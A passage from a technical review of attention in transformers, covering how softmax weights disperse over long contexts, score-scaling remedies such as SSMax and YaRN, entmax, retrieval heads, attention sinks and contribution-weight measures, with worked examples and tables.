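1. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer all lie in some bounded region.
2. The feed-forward parts are continuous functions, which map a closed and bounded region to another closed and bounded region.
3. The output of an attention head is a weighted average of value vectors, so it cannot lie outside the region they span, however many of them there are.
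4. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys therefore lie in a region whose size does not depend on $n$, and their dot products are bounded too.

The inequality then applies to every head in every layer. For any threshold $\varepsilon$, all the weights fall below $\varepsilon$ once $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta}/\varepsilon$.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, heads that attend to the whole context, and a fixed temperature above zero. The temperature divides the scores before the softmax, and lowering it makes the weights more concentrated. The conclusion may not hold for designs that break one of these assumptions. Veličković and colleagues mention attention without normalisation, where the weights need not add up to 1, attention restricted to nearby tokens, and discontinuous layers.

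Position encodings also affect how attention spreads. Rotary encodings, which are common in current models, rotate the queries and keys without changing their lengths, so the scores stay bounded. ALiBi, as Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, lowers each score in proportion to the token's distance, so the scores have no lower bound. If the penalty is 0.5 per position and all tokens are otherwise equal, the most recent token keeps at least 39 per cent of the weight at any length, because the other terms form a geometric series with a finite sum. However, a token 100 positions back gets practically nothing.

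How soon dispersion sets in depends strongly on $\delta$, the spread of scores in a head. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two of Google's Gemma models, using about 4,000 tokens of code. In the two-billion-parameter model, the average spread was 5.69. A head with that spread cannot give any of 4,000 tokens more than about 7 per cent of its weight. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the widest spread was 32.74. The theorem still holds for that head but has no practical consequence, because the upper limit on a token's weight stays above 1 until the context reaches about 170 trillion tokens.

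### One relevant item among many competitors

Suppose that one relevant item scores 8 and each of the other $n-1$ items scores 0. The relevant item's weight is

$$a = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + n - 1}$$

and since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the item counts for as much as 2,981 competitors. The table gives its weight at four lengths, together with the effective number of attended items calculated from the squares and from the entropy.

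| Items in context | Weight of the relevant item | Effective number (squares) | Effective number (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 19 | 2,070 |
| 100,000 | 0.029 | 1,180 | 81,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 102,000 | 979,000 |

The head is the same in every row, and so is the score gap. Only the number of competitors changes.

The two effective numbers differ by a factor of more than five at 1,000 items and nearly ten at a million, because squaring makes small weights count for very little. At 1,000 items, the 999 competitors together have a quarter of the weight. They contribute only about one part in 9,000 to the sum of squares, but 2.08 of the 2.30 units of entropy. At a million items, the competitors have 99.7 per cent of the weight, so the entropy version is close to the whole context length. The relevant item's 0.3 per cent is still 2,981 times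 the weight of any other item, and its square makes up about nine tenths of the sum of squares. The squares version reaches half the context length only at about nine million items.

Both figures are correct, but the squares version is more useful for detecting whether some item still stands out, and the entropy version is more useful for estimating how much of the context most of the weight covers. An auditor who reports that "the head attends to 102,000 items" should name the formula, because the other one would give 979,000.

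The theorem limits the weight of each item, but not the total weight of a group. If 1 per cent of the items are relevant at any context length, and each scores 8 above the rest, every individual weight still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the relevant items together keep 97 per cent of the weight. A document can therefore keep a stable share of the attention even as the weight on each of its tokens shrinks, provided that the document grows along with the context. The share of a single sentence shrinks as the context gets longer.

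### Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the length

Since the competitors gain weight by their number, one remedy is to widen the score gaps as the number grows. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, replaces the base $e$ in the softmax with the context length. If $z_j$ is the ordinary score of item $j$, the new weights, called SSMax, are

$$a_j = \frac{n^{s z_j}}{\sum_k n^{s z_k}} = \frac{e^{(s \ln n)\, z_j}}{\sum_k e^{(s \ln n)\, z_k}}$$

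where each head learns its own constant $s$. The second form shows that this is ordinary softmax with every score multiplied by $s \ln n$.

The logarithm is the natural choice because $n$ competitors at a gap $g$ below the top item have a combined weight, relative to that item, of about $n \cdot n^{-sg}$, or $n^{1-sg}$. As the context grows, this ratio shrinks toward 0 if $g$ is greater than $1/s$ and grows without limit if $g$ is smaller. Nakanishi proves that the largest weight approaches 1 when the top score exceeds the second by more than $1/s$, and approaches 0 when all the scores lie within less than $1/s$ of each other. In cases between these, the outcome depends on how many competitors score close to the top item.

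Nakanishi found the formula experimentally. A model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens, and these multipliers closely followed $a_1 \ln n + a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are fitted constants.

*YaRN* (2023), a method for extending the context of trained models, also multiplies the scores. If the new context is $r$ times as long as the original, it multiplies both queries and keys by $0.1 \ln r + 1$. This multiplies the scores by the square of that factor, or 1.63 when $r = 16$. The formula is a fit to the values that gave LLaMA models the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and no theorem supports it.

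Suppose the model in the example was trained on 1,000 items. Setting $s$ to $1/\ln 1000$, or about 0.145, makes SSMax identical to ordinary softmax at that length.

| Items in context | Ordinary softmax | SSMax | YaRN's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.029 | 0.86 | 0.996 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |

With SSMax, the effective number at a million items is 1.2 by squares and 5.6 by entropy, lower than at 1,000. (The last rows for YaRN extrapolate a long way, since its longest extension was 32-fold.)

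Scaling slows the loss of weight for an item whose gap is below the threshold $1/s$, but doesn't prevent it. With this value of $s$, the threshold is 6.9, which the gap of 8 exceeds. An item that scores only 6 above its competitors gets a weight of 0.29 at 1,000 items and 0.14 at a million, where ordinary softmax would give it 0.0004.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) provides a small confirmation of logarithmic scaling, using a task with tables of cards. The temperature that worked best for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, and the best one for 32 cards failed at 256 and above. Lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs grew gave correct results at every size tried, up to 364 cards.

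### How large the multiplier has to be

Multiplying the scores too much causes the opposite problem, since the head then copies one item and ignores everything else. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the boundary between the two failures in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*. In their simplest model, each token's normalised vector has length 1, and any two different tokens have the same dot product, $\rho$. The queries, keys and values are the token vectors, so a token scores 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token.

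Now multiply the scores by $\gamma \ln n$. The token's own term in the softmax becomes $n^{\gamma}$, and the terms of all the others add up to about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. For large $n$, the larger exponent wins, so the boundary lies where $\gamma = 1 + \gamma\rho$, or

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 0.5, the boundary is at $\gamma = 2$. Below it, the weights become nearly uniform, and the head replaces every token with almost the same average. Without a residual connection, the dot product between two tokens then rises from 0.5 to 1 in a single layer, making them indistinguishable. Above the boundary, each token attends only to itself and the dot product stays at 0.5. Exactly at the boundary, a token gives half its weight to itself and spreads half over all the others, and the dot product becomes 0.8. This abrupt change is called a phase transition, and the critical multiplier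 is of order $\ln n$.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the all-or-nothing behaviour results from the symmetry. They also analyse a version in which each token has a group of closer neighbours. Suppose that, in a context of a million tokens, a token has a dot product of 0.8 with 1,000 neighbours and 0.2 with the rest. If the group grows as $\sqrt{n}$ and $\gamma$ is between 0.83 and 2.5, the neighbours receive nearly all the weight in the limit of long contexts. This is closer to what a useful head should do, and the critical order is still $\ln n$.

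Other assumptions lead to other answers. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, study a network before training, when its weights are random and its scores follow a normal distribution. The mathematics matches a model from statistical physics, the random energy model, in which a system has a very large number of states with random energies. If the standard deviation of the scores is $b\sqrt{\ln n}$, the sum of squared weights approaches

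$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } b < b_c \\ 1 - b_c/b & \text{if } b > b_c \end{cases}$$

as the context grows. For unrelated tokens of unit length, the critical value $b_c$ is $\sqrt 2$. The scores must then have a standard deviation of about 3.7 for a context of 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million before the head starts to concentrate. At twice the critical value, the sum of squares is one half on average, which corresponds to two attended items.

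The square root arises because normally distributed scores thin out towards the top, so few competitors come close to the highest score. Chen and colleagues work through this case in an appendix and find that the gaps between neighbouring top scores shrink like $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, so a multiplier of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is enough to separate them. In their own model, all $n-1$ competitors are the same fixed gap below the top score, and the multiplier has to be large enough for that score to outweigh all of them combined.

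Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn this observation into a general theory. For a given head and query, let $N(t)$ be the number of items whose score is within $t$ of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical multiplier is of the order of

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

In the earlier example, $N(t)$ is 1 until $t$ reaches 8 and then jumps to $n$, so $\Lambda$ is $(\ln n)/8$. At 1,000 items, $\Lambda$ is 0.86, which is below the actual multiplier of 1, so the head concentrates. At a million items, $\Lambda$ is 1.73, which is above the multiplier, so the head disperses.

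The proof uses the bound $N(t) \le e^{\Lambda t}$. If the multiplier $\beta$ is greater than $\Lambda$, the exponential decay of the weights outpaces the growth in the number of competing items, and the top item's weight is at least $1 - \Lambda/\beta$. The top item therefore gets at least 90 per cent of the weight when $\beta$ is ten times $\Lambda$. As $\beta$ becomes very small compared with $\Lambda$, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero. The formula needs a unique top score because no multiplier can separate items with exactly equal scores.

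The published scaling laws then correspond to different ways in which competitors can crowd the top:

| Scores of the competitors | Growth of the critical multiplier |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a normal distribution | $\sqrt{\ln n}$ |
| All at one fixed gap below the top | $\ln n$ |
| All at one gap that shrinks like $1/\ln n$ | $(\ln n)^2$ |
| Keys in random directions in $d$ dimensions | $n^{2/(d-1)}$ |

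The third row is one way to justify a multiplier like YaRN's, which grows as the square of the logarithm for very long extensions. The last row comes from *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026). With random keys, a longer context contains keys closer to the query, and the multiplier has to grow fast enough that only a few of them keep significant weight. Going from 1,000 to a million keys raises the critical multiplier a thousandfold in three dimensions but only by a quarter in 64 dimensions, while $\ln n$ doubles. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the competing laws reflect different geometries of the scores and don't contradict each other.

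A multiplier below the critical scale $\Lambda$ may mean only that several items share most of the weight. Suppose that, among a million items, nine near-copies of the relevant sentence score 0.5 below it and all the others score 8 below. Then $\Lambda$ is the larger of $(\ln 10)/0.5$ and $(\ln 10^6)/8$, or 4.6. With a multiplier of 2, the relevant sentence and its near-copies still receive 97 per cent of the weight, but it is spread among them. This may not be a failure for a reader interested in the information rather than the particular copy.

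Hayase and Karakida checked the theory on two models by estimating the power of $\ln n$ at which $\Lambda$ grows. For Qwen-7B-Chat, tested at two and four times its training length, the estimates were 1.7 to 2.3 from the scores and 2.0 to 2.5 from the multipliers with the lowest perplexity. For a GPT model with 124 million parameters, trained with a free multiplier for each length, they were 0.5 to 0.7 from the scores and 0.35 to 0.46 from the learned multipliers. The scores and the multipliers are separate evidence, so their agreement is encouraging, but the estimated powers are rough. Between 64 and 1,024 tokens, the range used for the smaller model, $\ln n$ rises only from 4.2 to 6.9. The fit also leaves out the additive constant that Nakanishi included, which may explain part of the difference from a power of 1.

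### How entmax and top-k selection avoid dispersion

Softmax never gives an item a weight of exactly zero. Entmax does, which removes the need for ever larger multipliers. Its weights are

$$a_j = \big[(\alpha-1)\,z_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where the bracket replaces negative numbers with zero, and the threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to 1. The constant $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and as it approaches 1 the formula turns into softmax.

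With $\alpha = 2$ and a score of 8 for the relevant item, the threshold is 7. The relevant item gets a weight of 8 − 7 = 1, and each competitor gets a weight of 0 because its score of 0 is below the threshold. In general, the top item gets all the weight, regardless of context length, if its score exceeds every other score by at least $1/(\alpha-1)$, which is 1 for $\alpha = 2$ and 2 for $\alpha = 1.5$.

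Vasylenko and colleagues prove that adding an item with a low enough score leaves all the other entmax weights unchanged, whereas in softmax any addition reduces them. If only $s$ items have a weight above zero, the entropy is at most $\ln s$, so the effective number can't exceed $s$ by either formula. They also show that if $s$ grows no faster than $n^b$, with $b$ below 1, the entropy divided by $\ln n$ is at most $b$ in the limit. For softmax with bounded scores, the same ratio approaches 1.

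Entmax can still spread its weight when the competitors are close. With $\alpha = 2$ and a top item that scores only 0.5 above $n-1$ equal competitors, the top item gets slightly more than half the weight and each competitor gets $0.5/n$, so no weight is zero. With a million items, the effective number of items is 4 when calculated from the squared weights and 2,000 when calculated from the entropy. Entmax can also keep too few items. If the scores are normally distributed, the distance between the highest and lowest grows with the context, and a fixed threshold rule cuts off an increasing share of them. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a learned factor, which can rise or fall with context length, in a variant called ASEntmax.

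Top-k selection limits the spread directly. The head applies softmax only to the $k$ items with the highest scores, so the entropy is at most $\ln k$. With $k = 64$, the relevant item in the example has a weight of 0.98 at any length. But this doesn't ensure that the head attends to the right items, and a fixed $k$ can't suit both a query with one relevant item and a query with a thousand.

According to Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) in *DashAttention*, dispersion can return when a system selects which parts of the context to attend to. Scoring every token takes a lot of computation, so many systems divide the context into blocks, score a summary of each block, and let several heads share one selection. Some of these systems average the heads' softmax weights over the blocks before choosing the top $k$. Huang and colleagues prove that these averages disperse, and argue that the selection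 becomes noisy as a result. The proof doesn't establish how noisy the selection becomes, which has to be measured by experiment, because flattened averages can still rank the blocks correctly. If the heads use entmax instead of softmax to select blocks, the averages do not disperse, provided that the number of blocks with non-zero weight grows more slowly than the context.

By the removal formula, deleting an item whose attention weight is exactly zero leaves the head's output unchanged. An auditor can therefore rule out even a small effect of the item on that head's output at that position. The item may still affect the answer through another head, or through a token that attended to it in an earlier layer.

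### Score gaps that change with length

All of these results take the scores, or limits on them, as given. In the example, the gap is 8 at every length, but nothing requires a trained model to behave that way. The relation between the top item's weight and the scores is easiest to see in the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln \frac{a}{1-a} = g - \ln(n-1)$$

where $g$ is the gap to $n-1$ equal competitors. To hold the weight at 0.75 from 1,000 items to a million, the gap would have to grow from 8 to 14.9. The dispersion theorem does not forbid this. It implies only that, for a model with fixed parameters, the growth must stop somewhere, and the widest spread in the larger Gemma model was more than twice what this example needs. Training on long contexts could teach a model to produce wider gaps. The opposite could also happen, because a longer context may contain more passages that resemble the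 relevant one.

The weights alone don't distinguish these cases. A fall from 0.75 to 0.23 may mean that the context grew from 1,000 to 10,000 items at a constant gap of 8, or that the context stayed at 1,000 items and the gap shrank to 5.7. The head has become worse at distinguishing the relevant item from the others only in the second case. An auditor who compares attention at two lengths therefore needs the scores as well as the weights. *SharpDraft* (2026), a method for speeding up text generation, treats the number of keys and the contrast between the top keys and the rest as distinct causes in its analysis.

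Hayase and Karakida acknowledge the same gap in their theory, which predicts the critical multiplier from a set of scores but does not predict the scores from the architecture, data or training. Without that link, no theorem can give the length at which a particular model can no longer use a particular sentence. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large document collections to dispersion, but its evidence is experimental.

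Perfect concentration would not guarantee a correct answer either. At zero temperature, a head gives all its weight to the item with the highest score, so there is no dispersion. *Attention at Absolute Zero* applied this rule to already trained networks, and the networks were right on only 36.3 per cent of sets of 4,096 items, because small errors in the scores gave the wrong item the highest score.

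## Measurements of attention and contribution inside trained models

The dispersion theorems take a head's scores as given, so how widely the heads of a trained model spread their weight has to be measured. Even at ordinary context lengths, some heads put almost all their weight on one token, while others spread it across a hundred. In many models, most heads also put a large share of their weight on the first token, whatever the text is about.

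### Heads that copy from the context

A retrieval head is an attention head that picks out a token in the context and copies it into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads by planting a short statement in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asking the model about it. They recorded every head's attention weights while the model wrote its answer. They counted a head as copying a token if that token was in the planted statement, received the head's largest weight, and was the token the model was generating. A head's retrieval score is the share of the statement's tokens that it copied, averaged over about 600 tests.

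"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" scores each attention head by the share of a target statement's tokens that the head attends to most strongly as the model copies them from the context. It classes heads that score above 0.1 as retrieval heads. In the models tested, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads passed this threshold, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model adapted to long contexts, 12 retrieval heads were active in every test. Others responded only to parts of a statement, such as "in Dolores Park" in a sentence about eating a sandwich there. Fine-tuned models largely kept the retrieval heads of the models they came from.

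When Wu and colleagues then switched off the 50 or so highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the planted-statement test. Switching off random heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads lowered a score for overlap with the correct answer by up to 23 per cent, but it made little difference when the model answered exam questions directly from memory. These heads therefore carry information from the context to the answer. The experiment doesn't show which token an answer needed, because switching off a head removes the information it carries from every token.

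The recordings also helped distinguish two kinds of failure. When a model copied from the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong place. When it made up an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the input.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that help the model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. The score also considers only the top-ranked token, so a head with 20 per cent of its weight on the right word can score as well as one with 99 per cent.

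Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, looked for concentrated heads, whether or not they copied. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they found some heads whose entropy stayed below 0.00001, an effective number of 1.0000 items, and others whose entropy rose and fell along the text. A head could belong to either group depending on the input, so an auditor can't classify a model's heads once and rely on the result for every document. To save computation, however, they calculated these entropies from summaries of blocks of text, built from the largest and smallest entries of the queries and keys. These extremes tend to produce large scores, which probably makes the heads look more concentrated than they are over individual tokens.

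### Heads that read an average

In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, six of the twelve heads in the first layer have attention weights that fall off exponentially over roughly the last 50 tokens. A token's weight in these heads depends mostly on how far back it is and only weakly on what it is. If the weight falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens, the effective number of attended tokens is 100 when calculated from the squared weights and 136 when calculated from their entropy, and no token gets more than 2 per cent of the weight.

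The combined output of these six heads is close to a weighted tally of recent words, regardless of their order. Neurons in the following feed-forward layer use this tally to detect general properties of the text. One neuron, for instance, distinguishes British from American English. Its activation rises with words such as "colour", "labour" and "London" and falls with "color", "labor" and "Texas". The tally can usually be used to predict which kinds of text activate a neuron, although predictions of individual activations can be off by about 0.5.

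When an attention head spreads its weight over many tokens, it is unclear what it would mean to say that it "used" one of them, such as the word "colour". Suppose a head gives equal weight to 100 tokens, of which 20 are British spellings with a value of 1 and 80 are neutral words with a value of 0. The head's output is 0.20, and a neuron responds if the output exceeds 0.10. Deleting one British spelling lowers the output to 0.192, and deleting one neutral word raises it to 0.202. If only British spellings are deleted, the neuron stops responding after 12 deletions, regardless of which 12 are chosen.

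"Colour" therefore contributed a twentieth of the output, but no single word was necessary. The statement "the model used the spelling of the last hundred words" describes this head better than any list of tokens. The neutral words matter too, because the output depends on the proportion of British spellings as well as their number. To test the influence of such a property, an auditor should change the whole passage, for example by converting all its spellings to American ones.

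### How attention sinks arise

By 2019, researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large attention weights to separator tokens, which mark the boundaries between passages. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, while looking for an efficient way to run language models on endless streams of text. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache worked until the first few tokens of the text dropped out. Perplexity then rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens permanently in the cache solved the problem, even though they contained almost no relevant information.

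The removal formula may explain why the damage was so great. If the first token has 70 per cent of a head's weight, deleting it makes every other weight in that head about 3.3 times as large, and this happens in many heads at once.

The usual explanation for sinks starts from the rule that softmax weights must add up to 1. A head that looks for, say, the date of a meeting has nothing useful to add at most positions, but it still has to put its weight somewhere. A token with a value vector close to zero is a harmless place to put it. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, express this as a gate. If the sink's value is zero, the head's output is

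$$o = (1-a_{\text{sink}})\,\bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the other values, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. In the Tuesday example, this is 0.40 × 2.10, or 0.84. More weight on the sink would reduce the output without changing the balance among the other items.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a sink can switch a head off only if the sink's value vector is short. If the sink receives 95 per cent of the weight, the other tokens share only 5 per cent, which is not enough to cancel a long vector. The same head can still produce useful output for other queries that put less weight on the sink.

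Switching heads off may also help the model as a whole. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) summarises an argument that sinks slow the mixing of tokens in deep models, where repeated averaging would otherwise make the vectors at different positions too similar.

Some recent models achieve the same effect without using a real token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned constant with no attached value to the softmax denominator, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate learned gate. Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in these models. The weights on real tokens in GPT-OSS add up to less than 1, so an auditor can't compare them directly with weights from an older design.

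### How sinks distort attention maps and effective numbers

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often has the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The survey defines a sink as a token with a large weight but little relevant content, since a token with a large weight could also be the answer. On a heat map scaled to the largest weight, the sink appears as one bright column and the rest looks dark.

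In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured attention to the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B, using educational web text. The first token had an average weight of 0.708. The entropy of the attention weights, averaged over heads and layers, was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. These entropies correspond to effective numbers of 3.4 and 13.6 tokens, so excluding the first token makes a typical head's attention look four times as broad.

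The spread of weight among the other tokens adds to the entropy only in proportion to their share of the total weight. In a head with 0.708 on the first token, the split between that token and the rest accounts for 0.60 of the entropy, and the spread among the rest adds 0.292 × 2.61, or 0.76. The total of 1.37 is a little higher than the measured average because heads differ. The squares version is even more sensitive to the sink. With 0.708 on one token, it can't exceed 2, however widely the other weights are spread.

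Both 3.4 and 13.6 are exponentials of an average entropy, so they describe a typical head, and a few heads may still attend to hundreds of tokens. The 13.6 figure also covers less than a third of the attention weight.

### From value norms to contribution weights

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each weighted value vector rather than the weight alone. They first multiplied the value by the head's output matrix, so that the length measures what the head would add to the residual stream. They applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that separator tokens and punctuation had very large weights but generally contributed little.

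Separators tended to have shorter values when they received larger weights, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and value length. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gave common words shorter values than rare ones (rank correlation 0.75 between a word's rarity and its value length), while its attention weights had almost no relation to rarity. In a system that translated German into English, the norms matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

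These results supported a suggestion by Clark and colleagues in 2019 that attention to separators in BERT serves as a no-op, an operation with no effect. But scores based on vector length ignore direction, so two long vectors both get high scores even if they cancel completely.

Contribution weights, the measure that Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose, take direction into account. For a head with output $o$, the contribution weight of item $j$ is

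$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot a_j v_j}{\|o\|^2} = a_j \times \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|} \times \cos(o, v_j)$$

where $v_j$ now includes the output matrix. The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the value points in the same direction as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. Contribution weights can therefore be negative, but they add up to 1. In the Tuesday example, each copy of the sentence has a contribution weight of 0.48 / 0.84, or 0.57, the Monday note has −0.14, and the start token and room number have 0. A second version divides by the combined output of all the heads in a layer, which also shows how much each head matters.

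By the removal formula, deleting item $j$ changes the output by

$$\frac{o \cdot (o_{-j} - o)}{\|o\|^2} = \frac{a_j - c_j}{1-a_j}$$

along its original direction, as a fraction of its length. For the start token, this is 0.60 / 0.40, or 150 per cent. If the experimenter instead sets the value of an item to zero and leaves its attention weight in place, the output changes along its original direction by exactly $-c_j$.

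### Testing contribution weights by masking

The masking experiments in *Contribution Weights* use the second kind of change. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scored each token by its average contribution to all later positions, separately for each head and layer. They then set the values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, one layer after another, so that each change affected all the layers above. If the score is a good measure of importance, zeroing the top tokens should make predictions much worse, and zeroing the bottom tokens should hardly change them.

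The experimenters compared four measures: the attention weight alone, the weight times the value's length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the size of the contribution weight. They tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on school mathematics problems and web text of up to 512 tokens. On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best and attention weights did worst in all four models at every removal rate. Results on web text were similar, though the ranking was less clear for DeepSeek-7B when only a few top tokens were removed. Adding direction improved the results more than any other step. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, using contribution weights also let the experimenters mask more tokens before accuracy fell on several question-answering and language tests.

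This is good evidence that direction matters, but the test somewhat favours contribution weights. Within a layer, these weights measure exactly the effect of setting a value to zero, so the experiment mainly tests whether these local effects carry through to the model's predictions. Each score is also an average over all later positions, so it doesn't identify the tokens behind a particular answer.

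In the main test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also exempted sinks from masking, because masking them does disproportionate damage to the measures based on attention. They counted any token with a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start token as a sink. When they allowed sinks to be masked in an appendix, masking the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while masking those with the highest contribution weights made predictions worse more gradually. The paper presents the collapse as a failure of attention weights to distinguish structural tokens from meaningful ones. But by the test's own standard, masking important tokens should do great damage, so the attention weights had correctly identified tokens that the models couldn't do without. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the measures ranked some sinks as unimportant, and masking these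 hurt performance early. Excluding sinks makes sense when studying meaningful content, but the results then support only the narrower claim that contribution weights rank non-sink tokens better.

Contribution weights are more concentrated than attention weights among the tokens after the first. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the entropy over these tokens is 2.61 for attention and 2.27 for contribution, which correspond to effective numbers of 13.6 and 9.7 tokens. When the first token is included, contribution is less concentrated than attention, because the first token is an attention sink but does not dominate the contributions. The entropy of the contribution weights is then 1.79, or 6.0 effective tokens, compared with 3.4 for attention. The calculation ignores the signs of the contributions, so a contribution that opposes the output counts as much as one of the same size that supports it.

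### Whether sinks are idle

Attention sinks may do more than absorb spare weight, because a large weight can make up for a short value vector. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, examined five LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models and found that the median sink value was 5 to 30 per cent as long as a typical value in the same head. When they multiplied weights by value lengths, in about half the heads of Gemma-7B and 60 per cent of those in LLaMA-3.2-1B the first token was still the one that most often had the largest product.

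Sink values also consistently point slightly away from the values of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2, as found by both Mudarisov and colleagues and Cunningham and Muça Cirone. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that this lets sinks suppress noise. The values of ordinary tokens tend to share a direction, so many small weights on irrelevant tokens can add up to a noticeable output, and the sink subtracts from it. As they gradually shrank the sink's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily.

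Their other evidence is that a head's output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all the weight. If the sink has weight $\alpha$ and value $v_1$, and the other tokens have an average value $w$, then

$$\|o\|^2 = \alpha^2\|v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,v_1\cdot w + (1-\alpha)^2\|w\|^2$$

Suppose the sink's value has length 0.2, the average of the other tokens' values has length 0.5, and their dot product is −0.04. The output has length 0.20 when the sink has all the weight, but falls to a minimum of 0.15 when the sink has 78 per cent. If the two vectors were at right angles, the output would still have a minimum length of 0.19, at 86 per cent. A minimum therefore doesn't prove that the sink opposes the other tokens, although opposition makes it deeper. The shrinking experiment has a similar weakness. It removes the whole sink value, not just the part that opposes other tokens,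 so it shows that the value matters but not that suppression is the reason.

Results from Fu and colleagues help reconcile the two views. When they set the first token's value to zero in every head of Qwen3-8B, the model's average score on nine benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 64.1. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 75.4 to 50.3. The paper calls the overall loss negligible, which is hard to accept, although a larger model lost only one point on average. When they zeroed the value only in heads that gave the first token more than 75 per cent of their weight, the average didn't fall in either model. Performance seems to depend on the first token's value in some heads, but not in those that attend to it most.

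*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's value as a shared bias, a nearly constant vector that heads add at almost every position. A constant can strongly affect a calculation without containing any information about the input. If the first token is a fixed marker, its keys and values are the same in every context, because the first position attends only to itself. It therefore can't be the source of anything specific to a document, and an auditor can leave it out of a list of sources even though removing it would change the answer. This doesn't apply to sinks further into the context, which can contain information from earlier tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that found sinks on image patches in models that take both images and text, and a recent analysis that found structured, global information in a sink.

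### Sinks in vision-language models

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, October 2026) examined ten models that answer questions about images. It defined a visual sink as an image token that lies outside the object the question is about and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread equally. Seven of the models had strong visual sinks. Most of the sinks stayed in the same places when a generic prompt replaced the question, so those sinks can't be the result of the model searching the image for the answer.

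The table gives the visual sinks' share of the attention within the image, the length of their combined contribution relative to the output, and the same ratio for the text sink, a token near the start of the prompt.

| Model | Visual sinks: share of in-image attention | Visual sinks: contribution relative to output | Text sink: contribution relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
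| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

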